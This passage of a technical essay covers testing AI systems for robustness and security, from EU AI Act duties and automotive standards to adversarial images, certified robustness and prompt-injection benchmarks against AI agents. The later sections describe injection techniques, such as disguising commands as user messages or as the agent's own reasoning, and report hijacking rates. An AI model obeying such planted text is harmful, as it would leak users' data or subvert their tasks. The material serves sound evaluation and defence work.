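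Paragraph 4 therefore covers both rows of the unintentional column, internal and external. Paragraph 5 clearly covers the stranger with the tape, and probably the prankster too, because it depends on an attempt to alter the system's behaviour and doesn't mention a wish to do damage. It also covers the internal row, since its list of attacks includes poisoning training data and pre-trained components. The doubtful case is an employee who has permission to edit the training data and uses that permission to plant a backdoor. Such a person may not be an "unauthorised third party", although the list mentions poisoning without specifying who does it.

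The two duties also differ in strength. Nolte and colleagues observe that "as resilient as possible" is stricter than "resilient", so the article's wording requires a company to provide more protection against accidents than against attacks. They suggest this is because the provider can mostly control unintentional causes but not attackers. That explanation fits a weakness in the model better than it fits bad weather, although the provider does decide in which weather the system may operate.

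Assessors need different methods to check the two duties. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) translates the law into concrete activities for them. It lists stress tests, monitoring for changes in the data, controlled fault injection, and backup components for general resilience, and red-teaming for attacks.

Nolte and colleagues trace the division by intention to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The ethics guidelines of 2019 and a later white paper had both put resistance to attacks under robustness. The EU's Cybersecurity Act covers intentional and unintentional threats alike, so Nolte and colleagues say that the AI Act "artificially splits" the concept of cybersecurity. Although the term has different meanings in the two laws, a security certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity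 requirements of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as it covers them.

An older complaint is that the robustness duty is vague. Tamponi and colleagues object that the Act sets general objectives without parameters, metrics or thresholds. For example, paragraph 4 doesn't specify how many good candidates an AI system that sorts job applications may miss when applicants use an unusual layout. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act requires systems to perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle" but defines neither term. The defence is that a law that covers everything from hiring software to medical devices can't contain the numbers and has to leave them to technical standards. Tamponi and colleagues accept this but doubt that the planned standards will be specific enough. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* still describes the operational guidance for providers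 as limited.

The standards are also late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, cites their delay and slow preparations in the member states as reasons compliance has been more burdensome than expected. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the obligations for high-risk systems will now apply from either 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and the later one is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

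Article 15 applies to the stop-sign detector mostly indirectly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment that cars belong to a group of products that remain under their own sectoral laws for most purposes. Those laws will eventually include requirements that correspond to Articles 8 to 15. Until then, the industry's standards will be more helpful to a car maker deciding which team should handle which hazard.

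### The road-vehicle standards

Four documents cover most of the ground, and their scopes line up fairly well with the four classes:

| Document | Scope | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, functional safety | Hazards from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems | Mainly internal, unintentional |
| ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality | Hazards from functional insufficiencies, including those that foreseeable misuse brings out | Unintentional, both rows |
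| ISO/SAE 21434, cybersecurity engineering | Cybersecurity risks from the first concept to the scrapping of the vehicle | Intentional, both rows |
| ISO/PAS 8800, safety and AI | Unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by insufficient outputs, systematic errors or random hardware errors of AI elements | Unintentional, both rows, for the AI parts |

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by parts that break or were built incorrectly, such as a camera memory chip that fails and freezes the picture. If every part works as designed and the detector still misses a snowy sign, the hazard falls under ISO 21448, whose scope excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. ISO 21448 also applies if the detector misses a clean sign because of slight camera noise, provided the noise is normal for that camera.

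ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification, applies the ideas of the two older safety standards to components that contain AI. It doesn't add a fifth kind of hazard. A hazard can fall under both ISO/PAS 8800 and one of the older standards, so a team that counts hazards by standard will count some of them twice.

ISO 21448 also excludes cybersecurity threats, which leaves the taped sign to ISO/SAE 21434. A security team used to looking for intruders on the car's network may overlook the sign, because the tape never touches the car's electronics. The safety team may also overlook it, because its standard excludes attacks. The two teams should agree in writing on who tests for altered signs. They should do the same for backdoors, because the safety team will often be responsible for checking the training data, while the security team is responsible for anyone who might tamper with it.

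The distinction between malicious and deliberate acts also matters to the scope of ISO 21448, which includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the intended use, which it calls feature abuse. A driver who trusts the system too much and looks away for a few seconds is misusing it in a foreseeable way, whereas hanging a weight on the steering wheel so that the car detects hands, then climbing into the back seat, is feature abuse.

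In the four-class table, the weight is an external and intentional cause, because the driver wants the hand sensor to give a false reading. This is a simple form of spoofing. But the driver owns the car and does not want to crash, so a security team looking for hostile outsiders may well leave the case out, and a safety team can point to the exclusion in ISO 21448. Someone should still be responsible for the case, because once videos of the trick have circulated, it is hard to call it unforeseeable.

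### The case for ignoring motive

Some engineers think that analysis should start with the losses a system must avoid, rather than with the motives behind them. *Safety and Security Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Leveson, 2020) proposes a single definition and analysis methods that cover both safety and security. William Young and Leveson had already extended System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding safety hazards, to security under the name STPA-Sec. They argue that designers control their system and know it well, but have little control over attackers and little information about them. Threats are also numerous, while the losses to avoid are few. They therefore recommend identifying those losses first, then controlling the weaknesses that could lead to them, whoever or whatever triggers them.

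Applied to the junction, the method runs as follows:

1. Name the loss, which here is a death or injury in a collision.
2. Name the hazard, in the narrow sense of a dangerous state: the car enters the junction without right of way.
3. Name the unsafe control action, which is that the controller gives no command to brake before the stop line.
4. List the scenarios that could produce this action, including the snow, the tape, the camera noise and the backdoor.

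STPA-Sec does not consider motive until the fourth step, when it adds intentional actions to the scenarios. *STPA-SEC for AI* (2026), a set of slides from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, presents the same chain for AI systems. It states that accidents and attacks arise from the same design flaws and differ mainly in malicious intent, and that fixing a flaw may prevent both.

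The junction example largely supports this. Requiring the car to slow down at every junction until it has positive evidence of right of way helps against all four causes, and nobody has to work out who put the tape on the sign. A team that had first divided the causes between departments might have bought a snow filter and a tape detector without ever considering this rule.

One reply from security engineers is that an analysis built around unsafe actions can miss thefts of information. *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* describes the method as able to handle complex systems of people and machines, but less focused on matters such as data confidentiality. Copying the detector's weights doesn't make any car brake late, so the theft may not appear in the analysis, even though the copy would help an attacker find a tape pattern that works.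 This is partly a disagreement about priorities. Leveson wants security to broaden its focus beyond protecting information and keeping intruders out, while an engineer responsible for customers' data can't treat that protection as secondary. Analysts can reduce the gap by listing data disclosure among the losses in step 1, but they then need a way to trace where the data goes, which the adapted method supplies.

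Another reply is that the fourth step requires more information for attacks than for accidents. Engineers can find accident scenarios by asking what might break or go missing, but to find attack scenarios they also need to know what attackers want, what they can do and which parts of the system they can reach. *Limitation and improvement of STPA-Sec for safety and security co-analysis* (2016) reports a trial in which researchers in Vienna applied the method to a hybrid car's battery management system and observed several limitations in its security extension. One case can't show that the method fails in general, but it counts against the idea that adding the word "intentional" to the last step turns a safety analysis into a security analysis.

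The most serious difficulty is that a safeguard can become a target. The rule about slowing down depends on the evidence of right of way being genuine. A safety engineer might accept a map as a backup for the camera because the two seldom fail together, and Article 15 mentions backup plans as a way to achieve robustness. But an attacker can make them fail together by taping the sign and feeding the car a false position, so that it consults the wrong part of the map. The rule also gives pranksters a new way to hold up traffic, by doing anything that casts doubt on the right of way.

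These replies don't change the first three steps. A team can keep one list of losses and dangerous states for both accidents and attacks, and consider motive when it chooses and tests safeguards. For each safeguard, it should write down the assumptions the safeguard depends on, then ask how often each assumption fails by chance and how hard it would be for someone to make it fail on purpose.

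## Testing against spoofing and adversarial attacks

Spoofing and adversarial attacks are both in the external, intentional cell of the table. Spoofing misrepresents a signal's source, while an adversarial attack exploits how the model interprets a signal, which may be genuine. In the stop sign example, the camera accurately records the tape on the sign, but the model misclassifies the sign.

Tests for spoofing measure how well a system establishes where its signals come from, while tests for adversarial attacks measure how the model behaves on hostile inputs whose source is not in question. If a system could verify the source of everything it receives, its receiver would reject a fake satellite signal sent from a transmitter in a parked van, but its detector would still misread a sign altered with tape.

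Not all authors use the terms this way. Some count evasion, meaning any input altered during use so that the model gets it wrong, as spoofing, and would list the tape there. Others count spoofing, such as holding a mask up to a face scanner, as a form of evasion. Anyone comparing two hazard lists should check the examples under each heading before comparing the totals.

### False positions and false echoes

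A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. Civil signals have a published format and are very faint by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can imitate them and drown them out. The receiver then calculates the wrong position because the arrival times are wrong, even though its arithmetic is correct. Europe's Galileo satellites now sign their civil navigation data, which makes it hard to forge a new message. The signature alone doesn't stop someone from recording a genuine signal and rebroadcasting it late, because the recording still carries a valid signature.

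Testers should record how far the car is from its reported position when it raises an alarm, since a pass or fail result is too crude. If a false signal shifts the reported position sideways at half a metre per second and the alarm comes after 40 seconds, the car is then 20 metres from its reported position, possibly on a parallel road. Testers should also record the time to the alarm and how often the alarm goes off with genuine signals, for instance between tall buildings that reflect them. They should run the test in a shielded room or a simulator, because a false signal outdoors would also affect other people's receivers.

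Lidar measures distance by timing the echo of its own laser pulse:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. If someone else's pulse reaches the sensor after 100 nanoseconds, the sensor registers a surface at 15 metres where there is only air. One false point seldom matters, because the detector looks for clusters. An attacker who can add only a few points has to find an arrangement that the model will classify as a car. This attack is spoofing because the echoes are false, and it is also adversarial because the attacker chooses their arrangement to fool the model.

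Spoofing the sensor and fooling the model have different remedies. A sensor that varies its pulses can reject echoes that don't match, and further training may make the model harder to fool with a sparse cluster of false points. A test report should give the stage at which each attack failed. If the sensor rejected every false point, the test produced no evidence about the model, and a better laser could later get false points through to it.

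### Masks, replayed voices and two error rates

Systems that recognise people by face or voice face the oldest kind of spoofing, in which someone presents a fake to the sensor. It may be a photograph, a silicone mask or a recording of the customer's voice. Engineers call this a presentation attack, and the international standard for testing against it, ISO/IEC 30107-3, uses two error rates:

attacks accepted = attacks the detector takes for genuine / all attacks presented

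genuine users rejected = genuine users the detector takes for attacks / all genuine users presented

The standard's names for them are the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) and the bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER). Suppose a bank tests the detector in its face log-in and gets these results:

| Presented to the camera | Number | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
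|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs | 300 | 3 accepted | 1% |
| Silicone masks | 100 | 20 accepted | 20% |
| Genuine customers | 1,000 | 30 rejected | 3% |

Pooling the attacks gives 23 out of 400, or 5.75%, but that figure depends on how many photographs the laboratory printed. With 900 photographs and the same detector, it would fall to 2.9%. Under the standard, testers therefore report each type of attack separately. A thief who knows the results will bring a mask, so the relevant figure is the 20% for masks.

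Neither error rate means much without the other, since a detector that rejects everybody accepts no attacks. If the bank sets a stricter threshold, it might accept only 5 masks but reject 120 customers. With 10,000 log-ins a day, it would reject 1,200 customers instead of 300. That may be worth it for large transfers but not for checking a balance.

Small tests can also make a detector look more accurate than it is. If it rejects all 60 masks in a test, its true error rate could still be nearly 5%, since a detector that accepts one mask in twenty would reject all 60 in about 5% of such tests (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). This calculation assumes independent trials, and 60 presentations of one mask by one technician are hardly independent.

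A mask that passes the detector must still resemble the customer closely enough to pass the face matcher. If the detector passes 20% of masks and the matcher accepts half of those, 10% of masks open an account. Voice matching is much weaker against a replayed recording, because the recording is of the customer's own voice. Asking for a random phrase defeats an old recording but not software that can imitate the customer saying anything, so a test that uses only recordings is out of date.

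### What the attacker can know and change

Adversarial tests need a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can change. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) builds a risk assessment around the threat model. The system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider, and rates how easily that person could, for example, alter the model's inputs digitally. *FRAME* combines these answers with published success rates for each type of attack, so the same attack can be rated a serious risk from an employee and a negligible one from an outsider.

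An attacker at the roadside can put a pattern on a sign but cannot directly edit the pixels in the car's camera image. The pattern has to work in rain, at several distances and from whatever angle the car approaches. Attacks that edit the image file don't have to meet these conditions, so testing with them will usually overstate what a roadside attacker can do.

The attacker's knowledge matters as much as their access. In a white-box test, the attacker has the model's weights, and in a black-box test, the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. The white-box result is safer to plan with, even for a company that keeps its weights secret, because attacks developed on one model often work on another trained for the same task, and weights can leak during a product's ten years on the road.

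### The worst case within a limit

Researchers usually study adversarial attacks on pictures as a bounded worst-case problem:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the picture, y is the correct answer, f is the model, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The change δ can have any size up to ε. Size is often measured as the largest change to any single pixel value. With that measure, ε = 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another common measure is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Researchers keep ε small so that the correct answer stays the same.

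Trying every possible change would take too long, so projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises the loss fastest. PGD takes a small step in that direction, brings the result back within the limit if the total change exceeds it, and repeats, usually from several random starting points.

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model gets right under every change the search tried. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 clean pictures correctly and the search breaks 400 of those, its ordinary accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 55%. The 55% is an upper bound, because a better search might break more. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, point out that computing robustness exactly requires solving an NP-hard problem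 for every picture.

A search for adversarial inputs can also fail because a defence has flattened the model's gradients, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. Some published defences did this and appeared to work, though the model was as fragile as before. Ford and colleagues tested several of them in random noise and found that none improved accuracy there either. Noise is therefore an easy warning test, since a defence meant to withstand the worst small change is suspect if it does nothing against random changes.

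The limit ε on pixel changes leaves out attackers who don't need to be subtle. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) presents 7,500 unmodified photographs that sharply reduce the accuracy of image classifiers. An attacker who can choose any photograph could pick one of those (researchers disagree about whether adversarial inputs also count as out-of-distribution). Tape on a stop sign also breaks the limit, because it changes a few pixels a great deal. A stop-sign detector with excellent robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 still needs a test with tape, and neither test is likely to find a backdoor whose trigger nobody thought to try.

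### From random noise to the nearest error

For a simple model such as a linear classifier, the result of a random noise test determines exactly how small a successful attack can be, even though noise and deliberate attacks seem to belong in different categories. A linear classifier divides the space of all possible pictures with a flat boundary and gives one answer on each side. If a clean picture lies on the correct side at distance d from the boundary, the smallest successful attack has size d.

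Now add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can push the picture across. However many pixels there are, this part is itself Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If Z is a standard normal variable and Φ is its cumulative distribution function, the error rate in noise is

μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ)

Solving for the distance gives

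d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

If σ = 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong, then d ≈ 0.1 × 2.326 ≈ 0.23, because the inverse normal of 0.01 is about −2.326. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the typical length of the noise is σ√n = 0.1 × √150,528 ≈ 38.8. An attack can succeed with a change about 167 times smaller than noise that causes an error only 1% of the time. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of length 0.23 would move each value by less than a sixth of one brightness step.

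The gap exists because nearly all the length of random noise lies in directions that don't matter, while an attacker can put the whole change in the one direction that does. Ford and colleagues work the same example for smaller pictures with 3,072 values. The distance is still 0.23, since its formula doesn't include the number of values, and the typical noise length is 5.54.

Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how well the formula applies to them. For images from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation came from a model trained against attacks, whose nearest errors were further away than predicted.

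Individual pictures can differ a lot from the overall pattern. For one photograph of a panda, with σ = 0.08, the network classified 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, fairly close to the 0.189 found by search. But a search for any wrong answer found an "indri", a kind of lemur, at only 0.024. That distance fits a flat boundary only if about 38% of noisy copies were classified as indris. A tester who applied the formula only to the poodle error would have overestimated the panda's safety margin tenfold.

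Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that does not require a flat boundary. For any model, at least half of the noisy copies of a picture lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, provided that μ is below one half. The theorem gives no such guarantee for the clean picture. For example, a model could be right everywhere within 38.96 of the clean picture and wrong everywhere beyond. With the figures above, about 1% of noisy copies would still be errors, but the nearest error to the clean picture would be 38.96 away instead of 0.23. Real networks are unlikely to behave this way, but the example shows why the agreement for clean pictures is an experimental finding. Ford and colleagues report one real exception, a model of handwritten digits that resisted small attacks without doing better in noise.

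The formula also implies that security requires a very low error rate in noise. With σ = 0.1, pushing the nearest error out to 0.5 requires an error rate of Φ(−5), about 3 in 10 million. A tester can discover a 1% error rate with a few hundred noisy copies but would need tens of millions to confirm a rate that low. A noise test is therefore better at exposing a vulnerable model than at showing that a model is secure. In the conference version of the paper, Gilmer, Ford and colleagues (2019) recommend error in noise as a measure for defences because it is practical to compute.

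### Training against attacks, and proving a radius

The standard defence is adversarial training. At each step, the search looks for the worst change to each training picture, and the engineer trains the model on the altered pictures with the correct answers. In symbols, the training chooses weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

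Adversarial training with ten search steps per picture takes about eleven times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Ford and colleagues found that it increased the distance to the nearest error and improved accuracy in noise, but made the CIFAR-10 model worse in fog and low contrast. On the most severe contrast test, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. A car maker that used this method to protect a sign detector against tape might therefore cause it to miss more signs on a grey morning. This would replace an intentional hazard with an unintentional one, which the team responsible for attacks might never notice.

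Training on random noise takes less computation than adversarial training, but it helps less against attacks. It also doesn't ensure high accuracy on new noisy images. A model that Ford and colleagues trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

A certified radius is a different kind of evidence. It is a distance R around an input within which a proof guarantees that the answer won't change, whatever method the attacker uses. In one technique, randomised smoothing, the system makes many noisy copies of each picture, runs the model on all of them and gives the most common answer. If a share p of noisy copies, more than half, gets that answer, the certified radius is

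R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and p = 99%, R is 0.23, which was also the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier. For a system that votes, 0.23 is only a guaranteed minimum distance, but it holds even if the underlying network has errors much closer, because the correct votes outnumber the wrong ones.

The system can only estimate p. If the model gives the same answer for all 1,000 copies of a picture, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that p is at least 99.7%, which gives a radius of about 0.27. Even this takes a thousand runs of the model for each picture. The certificate covers only changes whose length is within the radius, so it doesn't protect against a large piece of tape. It also guarantees only that the answer will stay the same, whether or not that answer is correct.

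Testers can still combine the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a search for attacks reduces a voting system's accuracy to 55%, and certificates cover correct answers on 40% of the pictures at the same ε. Apart from sampling error, the true robust accuracy lies between 40% and 55%, and no attack within ε can push accuracy below 40%.

### Text that an agent takes for an instruction

Text has no comparable measure of distance, because one added word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Almost all evidence about attacks on AI agents comes from people and programs that try to hijack the agents.

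The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that the agent will process, as in the GitHub issue containing a request for a developer's credentials. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that the attacker needn't target anyone in particular, since one email sent to a thousand inboxes can hijack every agent that summarises it. Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a real prompt injection weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, through which a crafted email could expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has since fixed it.

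Planted text is spoofing when it is disguised as text from somebody the agent should obey. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) tests how much the disguise matters. An agent with access to a file of secrets had to summarise a web page containing a planted command to upload the file. When the command was disguised as a message from the user, most models obeyed it 0–2% of the time, and one obeyed it 26% of the time. When the page also contained text disguised as the agent's own reasoning, the rate rose to 56–70% for every model. The forged reasoning included a justification for complying, so some of the rise may come from persuasion rather than the false source.

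Other prompt injections don't disguise their source. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, the strongest attacking model was better than the others at making an unwanted action look like a necessary step in the user's task. Perfectly labelling the source of every piece of text might not prevent this, since an agent has good reason to use information from a web page. This kind of injection is closer to an adversarial attack than to spoofing. A hazard list can file prompt injection under spoofing for convenience, but the tests should include both kinds of injection.

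*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that illustrates a threat model for agents. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The attackers controlled part of one outside source, such as an email or a file. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, but the agent then had only one turn. In most scenarios, they also had to keep any sign of the attack out of the agent's final reply. In one scenario, they had to make the agent mark an urgent email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

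Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers rarely know so much about the conversation. That reasoning is fair for attackers' knowledge, but later tests showed that it doesn't hold for their skill. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and ran it against GPT-5.1 on scenarios from the same competition. It succeeded in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human testers.

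### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

Real attackers see how a defence responds and try again, so a useful test is adaptive, with an attacker who knows the defence and revises each attempt based on the last. Attacks from a fixed list do not change in response to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) traces the rule that tests should be adaptive to research on adversarial images, and notes that language-model defences have followed the same pattern, scoring well against fixed lists of attacks and then soon being defeated.

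Adaptive attacks can succeed far more often than fixed ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examines two defences that rely on prompting, one that marks which text to trust and one that repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. An adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences, and human testers also broke each one well over a hundred times.

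Kurakin and colleagues made the attacker itself into a team. Sixteen AI agents in eight pairs share notes and look at each other's best attempts, and each may query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 tries per scenario. The 100 scenarios use harmless goals. In one, the user wants to book a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the agent record blood-pressure readings. The measure is the attack resistance rate, the share of scenarios in which every attempt fails. It is the agent's counterpart of robust accuracy:

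attack resistance rate = scenarios with no successful attack / all scenarios

Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker and also the best defender against its own attacks, resisting 87% of scenarios through 150 tries and 66% through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 10% through all 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, resisted 1% each. Google's extra protections outside the model were off, so these figures describe the Gemini models rather than Google's products.

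Results from several tests show how much depends on the attacker. In each row of this table, the target stays the same:

| Target | What the figure counts | Weaker attack | Stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two prompting defences | Attempts | As low as 1% (fixed list) | Above 95% (adaptive search) | *The Attacker Moves Second* |
| GPT-5.1 | Scenarios | 13% (people) | 84% (GPT-Red) | OpenAI |
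| Gemini 4 Argon | Scenarios, 150 tries | 0% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 13% (Gemini 4 Argon) | Kurakin and colleagues |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts | 9.26% (older attacker) | 56.87% (newer attacker) | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | Attempts | 2.68% (older attacker) | 90.93% (newer attacker) | Anthropic |

The last two rows come from tests of coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan. Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the older version of Shade, but clearly less robust against the newer, better version. Anthropic regards the newer test as a stress test rather than a forecast, because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios it used for the evaluation and gave it 200 attempts at each.

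Attackers also learn from earlier attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues started their strongest attacker with no stored strategies, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted 35% of scenarios over 150 tries. When the attacker could save what had worked in earlier scenarios, the figure fell to 5%. A test that resets the attacker after every scenario may therefore overstate the security of a product used by millions of people, where anyone can reuse an attack that has already worked.

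### Reading a hijacking rate

Reports of hijacking rates often leave out how many tries the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for three budgets in a Gray Swan test: 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent chance p, the probability of at least one success in k attempts would be

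1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 4.7%, that gives 38% for ten attempts, close to the measured figure, and 99% for a hundred, far above it. So the attempts can't all have been equally likely to succeed. Attacks probably succeeded quickly in some scenarios and repeatedly failed in others, and an average doesn't show which. Reporting results per scenario as well helps an owner find weak features and remove them.

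The attacker's goal also affects the success rate. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compares fixed goals with goals close to the user's own task. On one benchmark, fixed goals worked on the first attempt 0.8% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.7% against Claude Opus 5, so the models look equally resistant. Goals that led to an incorrect result close to the intended one worked 13.7% and 3.4% of the time. When the nearby goal was harmful, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.4%. This supports Kurakin and colleagues' use of harmless goals, which they chose because a model may refuse a harmful action after the injection has already diverted it. A test with only harmful goals would miss those cases.

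An agent's environment can affect its resistance to attack as much as the model does. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model ran without safeguards in a graphical interface, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 web browser scenarios. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the user tries to override the rules, and on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material from tools. An agent's owner should look for the rate measured in conditions most like those the agent works in.

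Newer models often resist attacks better, but not always. SecurityWeek reports that an adaptive attack on an email agent succeeded 99.8% of the time with Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% with Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained against such attacks. But in *INFUSE* (2026), GPT-5 had an attack success rate of 26.3%, while the smaller GPT-5-Nano had a rate of 8.4%. The scoring method can also affect the results. Across all models in the same benchmark, a language model acting as judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while a set of programmed checks counted 15.4%.

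Readers can't always tell which system a rate describes. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 included a feature that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the test with the newer attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a hijacking, but a classifier decided which requests to pass on, so Fable 5.1 may have received the easier ones. The 56.87% describes the two models and the classifier together, and a team that rents Fable 5.1 with the feature turned on should use that figure.

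Anthropic adds probes that inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them. The probes cut the newer attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without the probes. The probes therefore add little protection unless someone notices the failed attempts and shuts the attacker out.

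Kurakin and colleagues conclude that training the model shouldn't be the only defence, and point to designs that use ordinary security engineering to limit what a hijacked agent can do. An agent that reads web pages but has no access to private files can't upload them, however skilled the attacker is. Testing that restriction is also much easier than testing the model, because a tester can directly order the agent to upload a file and see whether the system allows it.

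## Testing against out-of-distribution inputs

Tests for external, unintentional hazards measure how a model performs on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. If the system has an OOD detector, which rejects unfamiliar inputs, testers also need to know how many OOD inputs it misses and how many ordinary inputs it rejects.

### New classes, changed appearances and unusual forms

Unfamiliar inputs come in several kinds, and Ferreira and colleagues give examples from road scenes. In one, a dog runs in front of a car, and the car's model can't classify the dog correctly because it learned a fixed list of categories that doesn't include dogs.

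Fog or a dirty lens changes the picture without changing what is in the scene. Researchers call this a covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the probability that each answer is correct given the input, stays the same.

Inputs may also show a familiar object in an unfamiliar form. A pedestrian detector trained on pictures taken in summer may miss somebody in a long coat and a hood, even though "pedestrian" is one of its classes.

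| Kind | Example | Can the model give the right answer? | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New class | Dog on the road | No | A safe reaction that doesn't need the right label |
| Changed appearance | Fog, dirty lens | Often | Image clean-up, backup sensor |
| Familiar object, unfamiliar form | Pedestrian in winter clothes | Often | Detecting something that stays the same, such as faces |

The term "semantic shift" can mislead anyone comparing test reports. Ferreira and colleagues use it for familiar objects in unfamiliar forms, while *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses it for new classes.

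Sometimes the right answer changes even though the inputs look the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. A detector that examines only the inputs can't find this change, so the team needs newly labelled examples.

### What counts as out of distribution

Nobody has a complete description of the distribution behind a training set, so there is no agreed point at which an input falls outside it. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, illustrate this by brightening pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes:

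| Brightness factor | Accuracy of the network |
|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 93.7% |
| 2 | 80.4% |
| 3 | 55.2% |
| 4 | 37.9% |

At factor 2, the network still classifies four out of five pictures correctly. A team could classify pictures as out of distribution when accuracy falls below, say, 75%. That rule is clear, but it applies only to sets of pictures, and a better network would change which sets count as out of distribution. Guérin and colleagues conclude that only the training data themselves are unambiguously in distribution.

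It may also be unclear which distribution to use for comparison. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) calls OOD detection "often a misnomer" for this reason. For example, a picture of a wet street at dusk is unusual compared with pictures from sunny afternoons in Arizona, but not compared with street pictures in general. *In or Out?* (2023), a study of detector benchmarks, notes that for many applications no fixed distribution can represent the unfamiliar inputs a system might meet. A test report should therefore name both the training data and the unfamiliar inputs used in the test.

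Leaving the operational design domain (ODD) is a different matter. People write the ODD as a specification, while the training set contains whatever they managed to collect. Suppose a stop-sign detector has a specification for daylight in any weather, and its training pictures show dry days, plus some dusk scenes that a supplier included by mistake:

| | Like the training pictures | Unlike the training pictures |
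|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | Clear sky at noon | Snow at noon |
| **Outside the ODD** | Dry road at dusk | Moonless night |

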